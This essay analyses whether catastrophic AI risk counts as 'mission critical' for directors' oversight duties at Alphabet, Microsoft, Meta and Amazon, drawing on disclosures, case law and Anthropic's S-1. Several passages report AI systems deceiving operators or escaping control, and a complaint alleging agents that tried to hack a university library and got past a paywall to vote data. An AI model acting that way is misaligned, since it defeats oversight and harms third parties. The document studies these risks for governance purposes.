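Microsoft divides the cost of AI infrastructure and training among its segments, generally in proportion to their gross margins, because, it says, "multiple segments benefit" from these investments. Microsoft also tells investors in its annual report that it is "investing in AI across the entire company".

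These statements help a shareholder distinguish a frontier laboratory from AmerisourceBergen's syringe pharmacy, which served one small market and had little to do with the rest of its parent. The laboratory's work goes into most of the company's products, so it is harder to dismiss as a remote subsidiary. The directors could reply that electricity and payroll are shared costs too. Sharing the cost of a technology shows that it is useful to many parts of the business, but doesn't establish how dangerous it is.

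### If a company had to withdraw a model

A regulator might order a company to withdraw a model after a disaster. At Alphabet, losing Gemini would affect search, office software, cloud services and the Gemini app, which has a billion users. The company could probably fall back on an older or smaller model, and its search engine was very profitable before Gemini existed. The loss would be expensive and would benefit rivals, but Alphabet would still have products to sell, unlike Blue Bell when it recalled everything it sold.

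Microsoft and Amazon depend less on any single model because they sell access to many. Microsoft offers more than 11,000 through its cloud, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two or three years, with most large customers using several at once. If he is right, a customer whose model disappeared could switch to another without leaving AWS. Microsoft's directors would surely also quote the company's statement in its annual report that no single licence or contract with an outside company is essential to its research and product development.

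Having many suppliers is little protection, however, if governments restrict frontier models as a class. Microsoft warns investors that governments may limit the development or availability of advanced models on grounds of "safety, cybersecurity, or national security". Such a restriction would leave the company with fewer uses for its many expensive chips. Microsoft's property, equipment and other long-lived assets grew from $301 billion to $476 billion in the two years to June 2026. In the latest quarter, about three-quarters of its capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, which lose their value within a few years even if restrictions prevent their use.

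How much a catastrophe would hurt sales also depends on its type. Blue Bell's customers stopped buying because they feared for their own safety. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen, an accounting firm would have no similar reason to cancel its office software, and shoe companies would keep advertising on Instagram. Most of the commercial damage would have to come from lawsuits and government orders. But if developers lost control of a model, and it deceived its operators or acted against their instructions, every business that had put the model into its own systems would have reason to remove it. The link between the danger and the company's sales would then be much more like the one in the Blue Bell case, and a shareholder could more easily argue that the risk was central to the business.

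### Building, owning, hosting and renting

The four companies are involved with frontier models in several ways, and their directors have correspondingly different things to oversee.

A company that builds a model decides how to train it, which dangers to test for and when to release it, so the board's duty to oversee the company covers these decisions directly. All four companies build models, although Google's and Meta's most clearly meet the thresholds in the new AI laws.

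A company that owns a stake in a developer mostly risks losing its investment. Microsoft holds about 25 percent of OpenAI and accounts for it by a method meant for investors with significant influence but not control. It tells investors that it has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with which it has arrangements. If OpenAI released a dangerous model over Microsoft's objections, Microsoft's directors could say they had no power to stop it. Courts have also been very reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks, and a bad investment is the classic example.

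The investments are large enough to affect the companies' profits. Amazon's pre-tax gains on Anthropic came to $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, equal to more than half of its operating income for that quarter. Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat, according to 2025 news reports based on court filings. A catastrophe caused by one of Anthropic's models would hurt three of the four companies at once, though none of them controls Anthropic.

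A company that rents out computing power may know little about the models its customers train with it. This business matters a great deal to Microsoft, which recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or 7 percent of its total. Some of that was a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing power. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the future payments that its business customers had contracted to make. If OpenAI had to stop operating, Microsoft would lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake, and might lose access to new versions of the models inside its products.

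Microsoft and Amazon also host other developers' models and sell access to them. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on chips of its own design. A host has much more responsibility than a landlord, because it can decide which customers get access, watch for suspicious use and switch the model off. If someone used a hosted model to attack a power grid, the host's directors could not blame the developer for how the host controlled access. Saying that the company did not build the model, or owns only a quarter of the developer, would not answer a claim that the board had no way of knowing who was using its cloud service and for what.

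### What the companies tell investors

Microsoft warns investors about AI at length under a heading about "reputational or competitive harm or liability". Most of the warning concerns biased data, inaccurate or offensive content, intellectual property, privacy, over-reliance on AI companions and new regulation. Microsoft also acknowledges that poor development practices could "cause harm to individuals, customers, or society", and that people may need to oversee agents that act on their own. Elsewhere it warns that malicious users may misuse its AI and that its efforts to prevent this may fail. Neither passage mentions weapons, mass casualties or a model that escapes control.

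Alphabet has told investors for years that AI can raise ethical, technological and legal challenges that could damage its brands. Meta warns in its annual reports that its AI investments may not pay off, and that AI could produce harmful or biased content and attract lawsuits and regulators. Amazon has mostly covered AI within broader warnings about competition, new technologies and changing laws. All three companies' warnings focus on reputation, regulation and return on investment.

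The companies are more direct in other documents. Each has published a framework on the dangers of its most capable models, as it promised to do at the 2024 summit in Seoul:

- Google's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that might resist human control.
- Microsoft's covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.
- Amazon's covers weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.
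- Meta's, in its 2025 version, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

In September 2026 Microsoft also published a code of conduct for its MAI models. According to 陆, the code bars the models from resisting or evading human control and from pursuing goals of their own. Microsoft evidently considers loss of control a serious enough possibility to write rules against it, but it did not mention that possibility in its main warning to investors about AI two months earlier.

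The difference affects what a shareholder can prove. Lawyers write the risk warnings in annual reports mainly to protect the company from suits over its share price, so leaving out mass casualties does not show that nobody had thought of them. But directors sign annual reports, and judges in *Clovis* and the AmerisourceBergen case used those signatures to help infer what directors knew. Thirteen Microsoft directors signed the 2026 report, so a shareholder can fairly say that they knew about misuse in general terms. It would be harder to show that they had read a safety framework written by engineers and policy staff, unless the board's papers included it.

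The frameworks make it harder for directors to argue in their defence that they considered an AI catastrophe science fiction, because their own company has published detailed procedures for preventing one.

### Who on the board is responsible

None of the four companies appears to have assigned catastrophic AI risk by name to a board committee. Boeing assigned aerospace safety to one after the 737 MAX crashes.

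Microsoft comes closest. Its full board oversees the risks of its AI strategy, and its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees its responsible AI policies. "Responsible AI" includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, and the committee also handles several other large subjects. This arrangement suggests that Microsoft sees AI as a commercial matter for the whole board, and AI's harms mainly as an issue of corporate responsibility.

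In 2024, the investment firm Trillium proposed that Alphabet's audit committee charter explicitly cover AI. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet has since agreed to create a risk and compliance committee, but it did so to settle the antitrust suit. Also in 2024, the AFL-CIO, a union federation, asked Amazon's shareholders to support a separate board committee on AI. Amazon's board replied that its existing oversight was enough, and most shareholders agreed. Meta has a privacy committee because the Federal Trade Commission required one in 2019.

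Boards seem to create specialized committees after a crash, a lawsuit or a regulator's order, so the lack of a committee for catastrophic AI risk may only mean that no such event has yet prompted one. A dedicated committee would help a shareholder show that the company considered the risk central, but it would nearly defeat a claim that the board had no system for monitoring the risk. Without a committee, that claim is easier to make, but the directors can cite the committee's absence as a sign that nobody at the company considered the risk central.

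### Alphabet

The case for treating catastrophic AI risk as mission critical is strongest at Alphabet. It trains its own frontier models, which support both of its large segments. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years. Because Alphabet relies mainly on its own models, it could not switch suppliers as easily as Microsoft or Amazon. California's and Europe's AI laws almost certainly cover it, so a shareholder could point to legal duties, which the claim will probably need.

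The directors' best argument is that Alphabet would survive a catastrophe involving Gemini. Half of its revenue comes from search, a business it built long before chatbots, and advertisers would have little reason to leave. The directors could add that the risk comes from one laboratory's work, which most employees have nothing to do with. These points are reasonable, but Boeing's directors might have said similar things about military aircraft. A judge who looked at Alphabet's prospects, as the court did in *Clovis*, would probably find frontier AI central to the company. The judge would be less likely to find catastrophic risk central too, though that would be easier to argue if the disaster involved a loss of control over Gemini itself.

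### Microsoft

Microsoft has done more than the other three companies to tell investors that AI is its core business. It has named its largest segment after AI agents, it discloses how much it earns from AI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, talks mostly about AI. A shareholder would need little argument to show that AI is commercially central to the company.

The risk is harder to attribute to Microsoft, because the most capable models it sells come from other developers. But according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call with investors, Microsoft wants its own MAI models to approach the abilities of leading models within three to six months of those models' release. A model that reaches those abilities a few months late has most of the same dangers. If Microsoft achieves this, its directors will gradually become less able to argue that dangerous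 models are other companies' products.

For now, a claim about how Microsoft controls access to the models it hosts looks more promising than one about how it trains its own. Microsoft would remain profitable if it lost either the hosted models or its own, since office software and related products earned 54 percent of its operating income in the year to June. The case against Microsoft is weaker than the one against Alphabet, despite the stronger commercial facts, because it is uncertain whether California's law covers Microsoft's own models and because a court would apply Washington's law on directors' duties.

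### Meta

Of the four companies, Meta has the widest gap between the danger its frontier AI could pose and how much its business depends on that AI. Meta builds frontier models itself, so the danger comes from its own decisions. It released many of its Llama models for anyone to download, and it cannot withdraw the copies people have already made. Yet 98 percent of its revenue comes from advertising. Meta uses AI heavily to choose which posts and advertisements people see, but it relies mainly on specialized ranking systems that could keep running if it shut down its general-purpose models.

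A shareholder arguing that frontier AI is central to Meta would have to rely on the company's plans. Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025, or 36 percent of its revenue, and had no large cloud business through which to rent out spare capacity, so in that respect it has bet more on its own AI than Amazon has. But Meta made a similar bet on virtual worlds, changing its name in 2021 to show its commitment. Its advertising business kept growing even though Reality Labs, the division behind that effort, lost about $19 billion in 2025 alone. Heavy spending is evidence of what a founder with voting control believes in, but not that the company would fail if he were wrong.

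Of the four companies, Meta has the weakest case for calling catastrophic AI risk mission critical based on AI's share of the business. The claim would have to rest mostly on the danger and on regulation under the European rules and very probably California's.

### Amazon

AWS would be an obvious answer if a court asked which of Amazon's businesses was mission critical. It supplies most of the company's profit and is the main reason for its $220 billion spending plan. But AWS customers mostly buy computing, storage and other developers' models. Amazon's own Nova models play a much smaller role, and it is unclear whether California's law covers them.

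Amazon could also absorb a failure in AI better than most companies. In the quarter to September, Amazon (2026) reported the highest operating margin in its history, and its advertising sales alone came to $19.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). If only model-building is considered, the claim that catastrophic AI risk is mission critical would be weakest for Amazon among the four companies.

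A shareholder might do better to present an AI catastrophe at Amazon as a failure of cloud security. Businesses and governments trust AWS with their most sensitive systems, so its security is central to the company. The shareholder could make this argument if attackers used a model hosted on AWS to break into other customers' systems, or if an AI agent running there got out of control. The SolarWinds ruling supports treating cloud security risk as mission critical, but the shareholder would probably still have to name a law that Amazon had broken.

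## Whether the size of a possible catastrophe can make a risk mission critical

The directors of Alphabet or Amazon could admit that frontier models are dangerous but argue that they are too small a part of the business to be mission critical. A shareholder might reply that the size of the possible loss makes the risk mission critical, whatever share of revenue the models bring in. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the lawsuits, government orders and lost customers might cost the company far more than the model business was ever worth. No court appears to have adopted this argument, and few people have made it.

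### Who makes the argument

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from an ethics centre at Harvard University, comes closest to arguing that the size of a possible catastrophe can make a risk mission critical. It concedes that Delaware's courts have given no clear test for what is mission critical. But it argues that because AI could have an "oversized impact", an AI application might plausibly be the "extreme hypothetical" that Glasscock mentioned in the SolarWinds case, and so might meet the mission-critical standard.

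Glasscock's hypothetical concerned whether directors could ever be liable for a lawful business risk, which is a separate question from whether the risk is mission critical. Extreme danger might help a shareholder prove bad faith, because it makes an honest mistake harder to believe, but that does not show that the risk is central to the company.

The post also sorts the decided cases by type, and none of the types depends on how many people a failure might hurt. At Blue Bell, Boeing, Clovis and AmerisourceBergen, breaking the law could impair the company's ability to do business. SolarWinds relied heavily on cybersecurity, the risk was widespread, and there was non-binding guidance for boards to act on it.

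Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) examines recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes the code, models or training methods that produce its successors. It argues that a company with ten product lines that all run on such a system is more exposed than a single-product company, because one failure would spread to all ten at once and the directors could not call it a local loss. This is a good reason to doubt that having many products always spreads the risk. But the argument depends on how many products a failure would reach, and a model that only one research team uses could do more damage than one that runs in every product. The author acknowledges that no court has yet called the safety of such systems mission critical.

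Climate change is the nearest comparison, since it too could do enormous harm to people who have no dealings with the company. Williams (2025) argues that directors' oversight duties require attention to climate change, particularly where it affects "mission-critical" aspects of their own company. Shapira, in *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties*, likewise asks whether a risk is critical to the company's success, and suggests looking at how badly it could damage the company's reputation. He reads Boeing as extending the stricter scrutiny beyond single-product companies to very large companies with many units, yet he expects climate risk to be critical at only a limited number of companies. If the size of a global disaster were enough to make a risk critical, climate risk would be critical at every large emitter.

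### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a company is worth $2 trillion and its frontier-model business is worth $100 billion. A disaster involving one of its models would cost the company $1 trillion, and the chance of such a disaster is 0.1 percent a year.

| Measure | Calculation | Share of the company's value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the model business | $100 billion ÷ $2 trillion | 5% | A minor business |
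| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion ÷ $2 trillion | 50% | A threat to the whole company |
| Expected loss per year | 0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion | 0.05% | A trivial cost |

The shareholder would quote the 50 percent, and the directors would quote either of the other figures. All three are correct.

The expected loss depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the probability were 1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $10 billion, or 0.5 percent of the company's value. The probability would have to be 10 percent a year for the expected loss to reach 5 percent, the model business's own share of that value. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. But that estimate is not a yearly figure, and it does not concern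 any one company's models.

On the same numbers, a board concerned only with profit would keep the business. A business worth $100 billion might earn $5 billion a year. If those earnings don't already account for the disaster, the company would still gain an average of $4 billion a year after subtracting the expected loss. Shareholders would therefore not want the directors to close the business unless the chance of disaster reached 0.5 percent a year.

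They would want the directors to monitor it, because monitoring costs little. Suppose a board committee and the testing it demanded cost $20 million a year and cut the chance of disaster from 0.10 to 0.09 percent. The expected saving would be $100 million a year. Even by the measure that makes the risk look smallest, directors have no good reason to have no monitoring system. But a board that passes up a worthwhile safeguard may only be careless, which is not bad faith.

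### Which measure the cases resemble

Judges in these cases hardly consider expected loss. The Delaware Supreme Court did not ask how likely a listeria outbreak was in any given year, and Zurn did not multiply the probability of a crash by the loss it would cause. By the time a judge rules, the disaster has usually happened, so its earlier probability matters mainly as evidence of what the directors knew.

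The potential loss fits the judges' reasoning better than the share of the business does. In the Blue Bell and Clovis cases, the judges were in effect asking what a failure would do to the company. But at Blue Bell the share of the business and the potential loss were both close to 100 percent, and at Clovis they were nearly as high, so neither case shows what a judge would do when the share is 5 percent and the potential loss is 50 percent.

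AmerisourceBergen is a better test, because its tiny syringe pharmacy did the company disproportionate damage. But Glasscock did not rely on the size of the penalties when using the mission-critical label there, and the special committee rejected the label for the pharmacy even though it knew exactly how much the pharmacy had cost the company. *Citigroup* also does not help a shareholder who relies only on the size of a loss.

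A large potential loss is therefore good evidence that a risk is central, and a judge could reasonably weigh it alongside evidence of regulation, public danger and the company's plans, but no decision treats it as sufficient. In the example, the directors could also reply that a company that loses 50 percent of its $2 trillion value is still one of the largest in the world.

### Only the company's own loss counts

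An AI catastrophe could cost the public far more than it costs the developer. Suppose the disaster in the example did $10 trillion of damage and the company paid $1 trillion of it. The expected harm would be $10 billion a year, twice what the model business earns. The company would bear only $1 billion of that a year, so it would still expect to profit. Economists call the remaining $9 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the business.

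James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to hold its directors responsible for such costs. He pointed out that prudent investors diversify, so most of Meta's shareholders own shares across the whole economy. As of June 2023, institutions held 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of these institutions must diversify by law. If Meta profits by harming the economy, these investors may lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. McRitchie argued that Meta's directors therefore owed duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and had breached those duties by putting Meta's profits ahead of, among other things, teenagers' mental health. As a fallback, he suggested limiting the new duties to companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

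In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024) dismissed the suit. He wrote that directors owe their duties to the corporation and *its* stockholders, meaning stockholders as investors in that one company. He found this so basic that no Delaware decision had needed to state it, and he traced it through decades of Delaware Supreme Court rulings, which he had no power to change.

*McRitchie* severely limits the argument from magnitude, although it was not an oversight case. One complaint was that Meta's board watched for dangers to the community only if they also threatened Meta, and had no mandate to monitor risks to the wider economy. After the ruling, a board can lawfully design its monitoring that way. To show that catastrophic AI risk is mission critical, a shareholder therefore has to show what a catastrophe would do to the company. Ten thousand deaths would count because of the lawsuits,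 bans and boycotts that followed them.

Laster wrote that directors can and should consider whether their company harms the economy, because a company that becomes a "pariah" by doing so consistently or profoundly will not create lasting value for its own stockholders. This is the shareholder's best passage in the opinion, since causing a disaster with mass casualties would be one of the quickest ways to become a pariah. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) also distinguishes what the law requires boards to do about outside harm from what it allows them to do. A board may spend money on preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt others, but its directors face personal liability for inattention only if the risk is critical to the company, as Shapira puts it.

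Laster thought externalities mattered, but he called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing" them and said regulation was a better one, since directors must obey it even when breaking it would be profitable. California's and New York's AI laws take harm to third parties into account, so the size of a possible disaster matters much more under those statutes than under corporate law.

A company can also choose a different duty for its directors. Laster noted that a charter could direct the board to serve diversified investors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. None of the four diversified companies has taken that form, so their directors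 do not have this wider duty to consider a catastrophe.

### What a subsidiary can shield

The company's own loss may be smaller still if a subsidiary runs the model business. The US Supreme Court restated in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent company is generally not liable for a subsidiary's debts just because it owns or controls the subsidiary. The parent can be liable in some cases, for instance when it took part in the wrongdoing itself or when the separation between the two companies is a sham.

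Suppose that victims in the example could sue only a subsidiary that held just the model business. They could recover at most its assets, worth $100 billion, so the parent's loss from damages would fall from $1 trillion to $100 billion, or from 50 percent of its value to 5 percent. The argument from magnitude would then reduce to the argument from share of the business, which the shareholder was trying to avoid.

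At Alphabet and Meta, a subsidiary may not contain the losses from an AI catastrophe. In the California suit over frontier AI, Platkin LLP's complaint names Alphabet's subsidiary Google LLC, not Alphabet itself. But Google LLC also runs search and most of Alphabet's other profitable businesses, so a judgment against it could reach most of what Alphabet owns. For Meta, the complaint names the parent, Meta Platforms, Inc. If the parent itself builds the models, the losses would not be confined to a subsidiary.

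Limited liability also protects only against debts, not against lost customer trust or government restrictions on a company's products. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how much such losses and restrictions can matter even when nobody has been hurt. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful military use. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), while the company's technical staff were in Washington arguing against an export control. Anthropic has fought the designation in court with mixed results, and it told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm"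 however the litigation ends.

That dispute was about policy. If a government believed a model had helped to kill people, it would presumably act faster and go further, and it would have no reason to care which subsidiary had trained the model.

### Survival and the size of the loss

Directors of a diversified company can say that its other businesses would let it survive a disaster that would destroy a smaller developer. This is true in the example, where a $100 billion developer with the same models and no other assets would lose everything, while the diversified company would still be worth $1 trillion.

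But the diversified company's shareholders would lose ten times as much. The smaller developer's shareholders can lose only the $100 billion their company is worth, and the victims go unpaid for the rest. Victims can claim against the larger company's $2 trillion, so it pays the full $1 trillion. Diversification makes ruin less likely, but it increases shareholders' losses if the disaster is large enough.

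Which of these matters depends on what "mission critical" means. If it means a threat to the company's existence, the smaller developer's board has the stricter duty and the larger company's may not. If it means a threat of severe loss, which is how the courts use "corporate trauma", the larger company's board has at least as much to monitor. The courts have used both ideas without separating them, because Blue Bell suffered a severe loss that also threatened its existence. The wording favors the directors, but the purpose favors the shareholder, since a derivative suit exists to recover the company's losses, and $1 trillion is a larger loss than $100 billion.

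### A disaster without precedent

A judge who accepted that the size of the possible loss made a risk mission critical would still want to know what the directors had been told. Airplanes had crashed and food had poisoned people long before the Boeing and Blue Bell cases. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that the AI laws describe, so directors of technology companies have had fewer clear warnings.

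Shapira gives hindsight bias as a further reason for caution. Judges who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was obvious, and he considers this a bigger problem when the risk is not a legal one. The argument from magnitude makes the bias worse, because the larger the disaster, the harder it is to believe that sensible people failed to see it coming, even if the evidence beforehand was thin.

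Smaller incidents may give a board some warning of a catastrophe. Platkin LLP's complaint alleges that in 2026 several frontier developers were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which models had acted without human control. In one, an agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. In another, an agent got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. If a board knew that its company's own agents had done such things, the incidents would be a useful warning of a later, larger intrusion. They would provide little evidence about whether a model might help a terrorist make a pathogen.

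The lack of precedent weakens a red-flag claim much more than a no-system claim, which does not require an ignored warning. The shareholder must still show that the directors knew they should be monitoring the risk, and the possible scale of the disaster is relevant to whether they knew. The best evidence would be a record of direct advice to the directors. Stanford Law School's post suggests that a shareholder could plead bad faith if directors had been told that a design would make a self-improving system progressively impossible to monitor, and had gone ahead without requiring adequate controls.

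### What developers have said about the loss

Developers' statements answer some of these objections. In share-offering documents first made public on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and described how such an event could affect its finances. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by Nolan, that the harm could be so great that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," would have enough capacity to cover it. It repeated the warning in an amended filing on 10 November.

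Under *McRitchie*, the sentence about insurance is more useful to a shareholder than Google DeepMind's more alarming warning about the destruction of humanity, because it concerns the developer's own finances. If insurers cannot pay for a catastrophe, the company bears the cost until its money runs out, and that is the loss to the company that the shareholder has to prove.

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company also disclosed indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit. *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (Semafor, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle AI lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover the risk.

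These statements are limited evidence. Like the warnings in annual reports, they are partly legal protection, so they may well include remote dangers. Insurers may also hesitate for reasons other than the size of the possible losses. EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses. On the other hand, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic understated the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal business.

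None of the four diversified companies appears to have given investors a comparable warning about insurance. Microsoft's warning about harm to society is the closest, but it does not indicate how large the harm could be. In his remarks on the dangers of AI, Mark Zuckerberg does not estimate what those dangers could cost Meta.

A shareholder of Alphabet or Meta could cite Anthropic's warning, since both companies build models similar to Anthropic's. The directors would answer that Anthropic has no search engine or social network to absorb a loss. But the amount the insurance industry can cover does not depend on what else a policyholder sells. If losses from a catastrophe exceeded that amount, the victims' lawyers would pursue Alphabet's other businesses for the rest.
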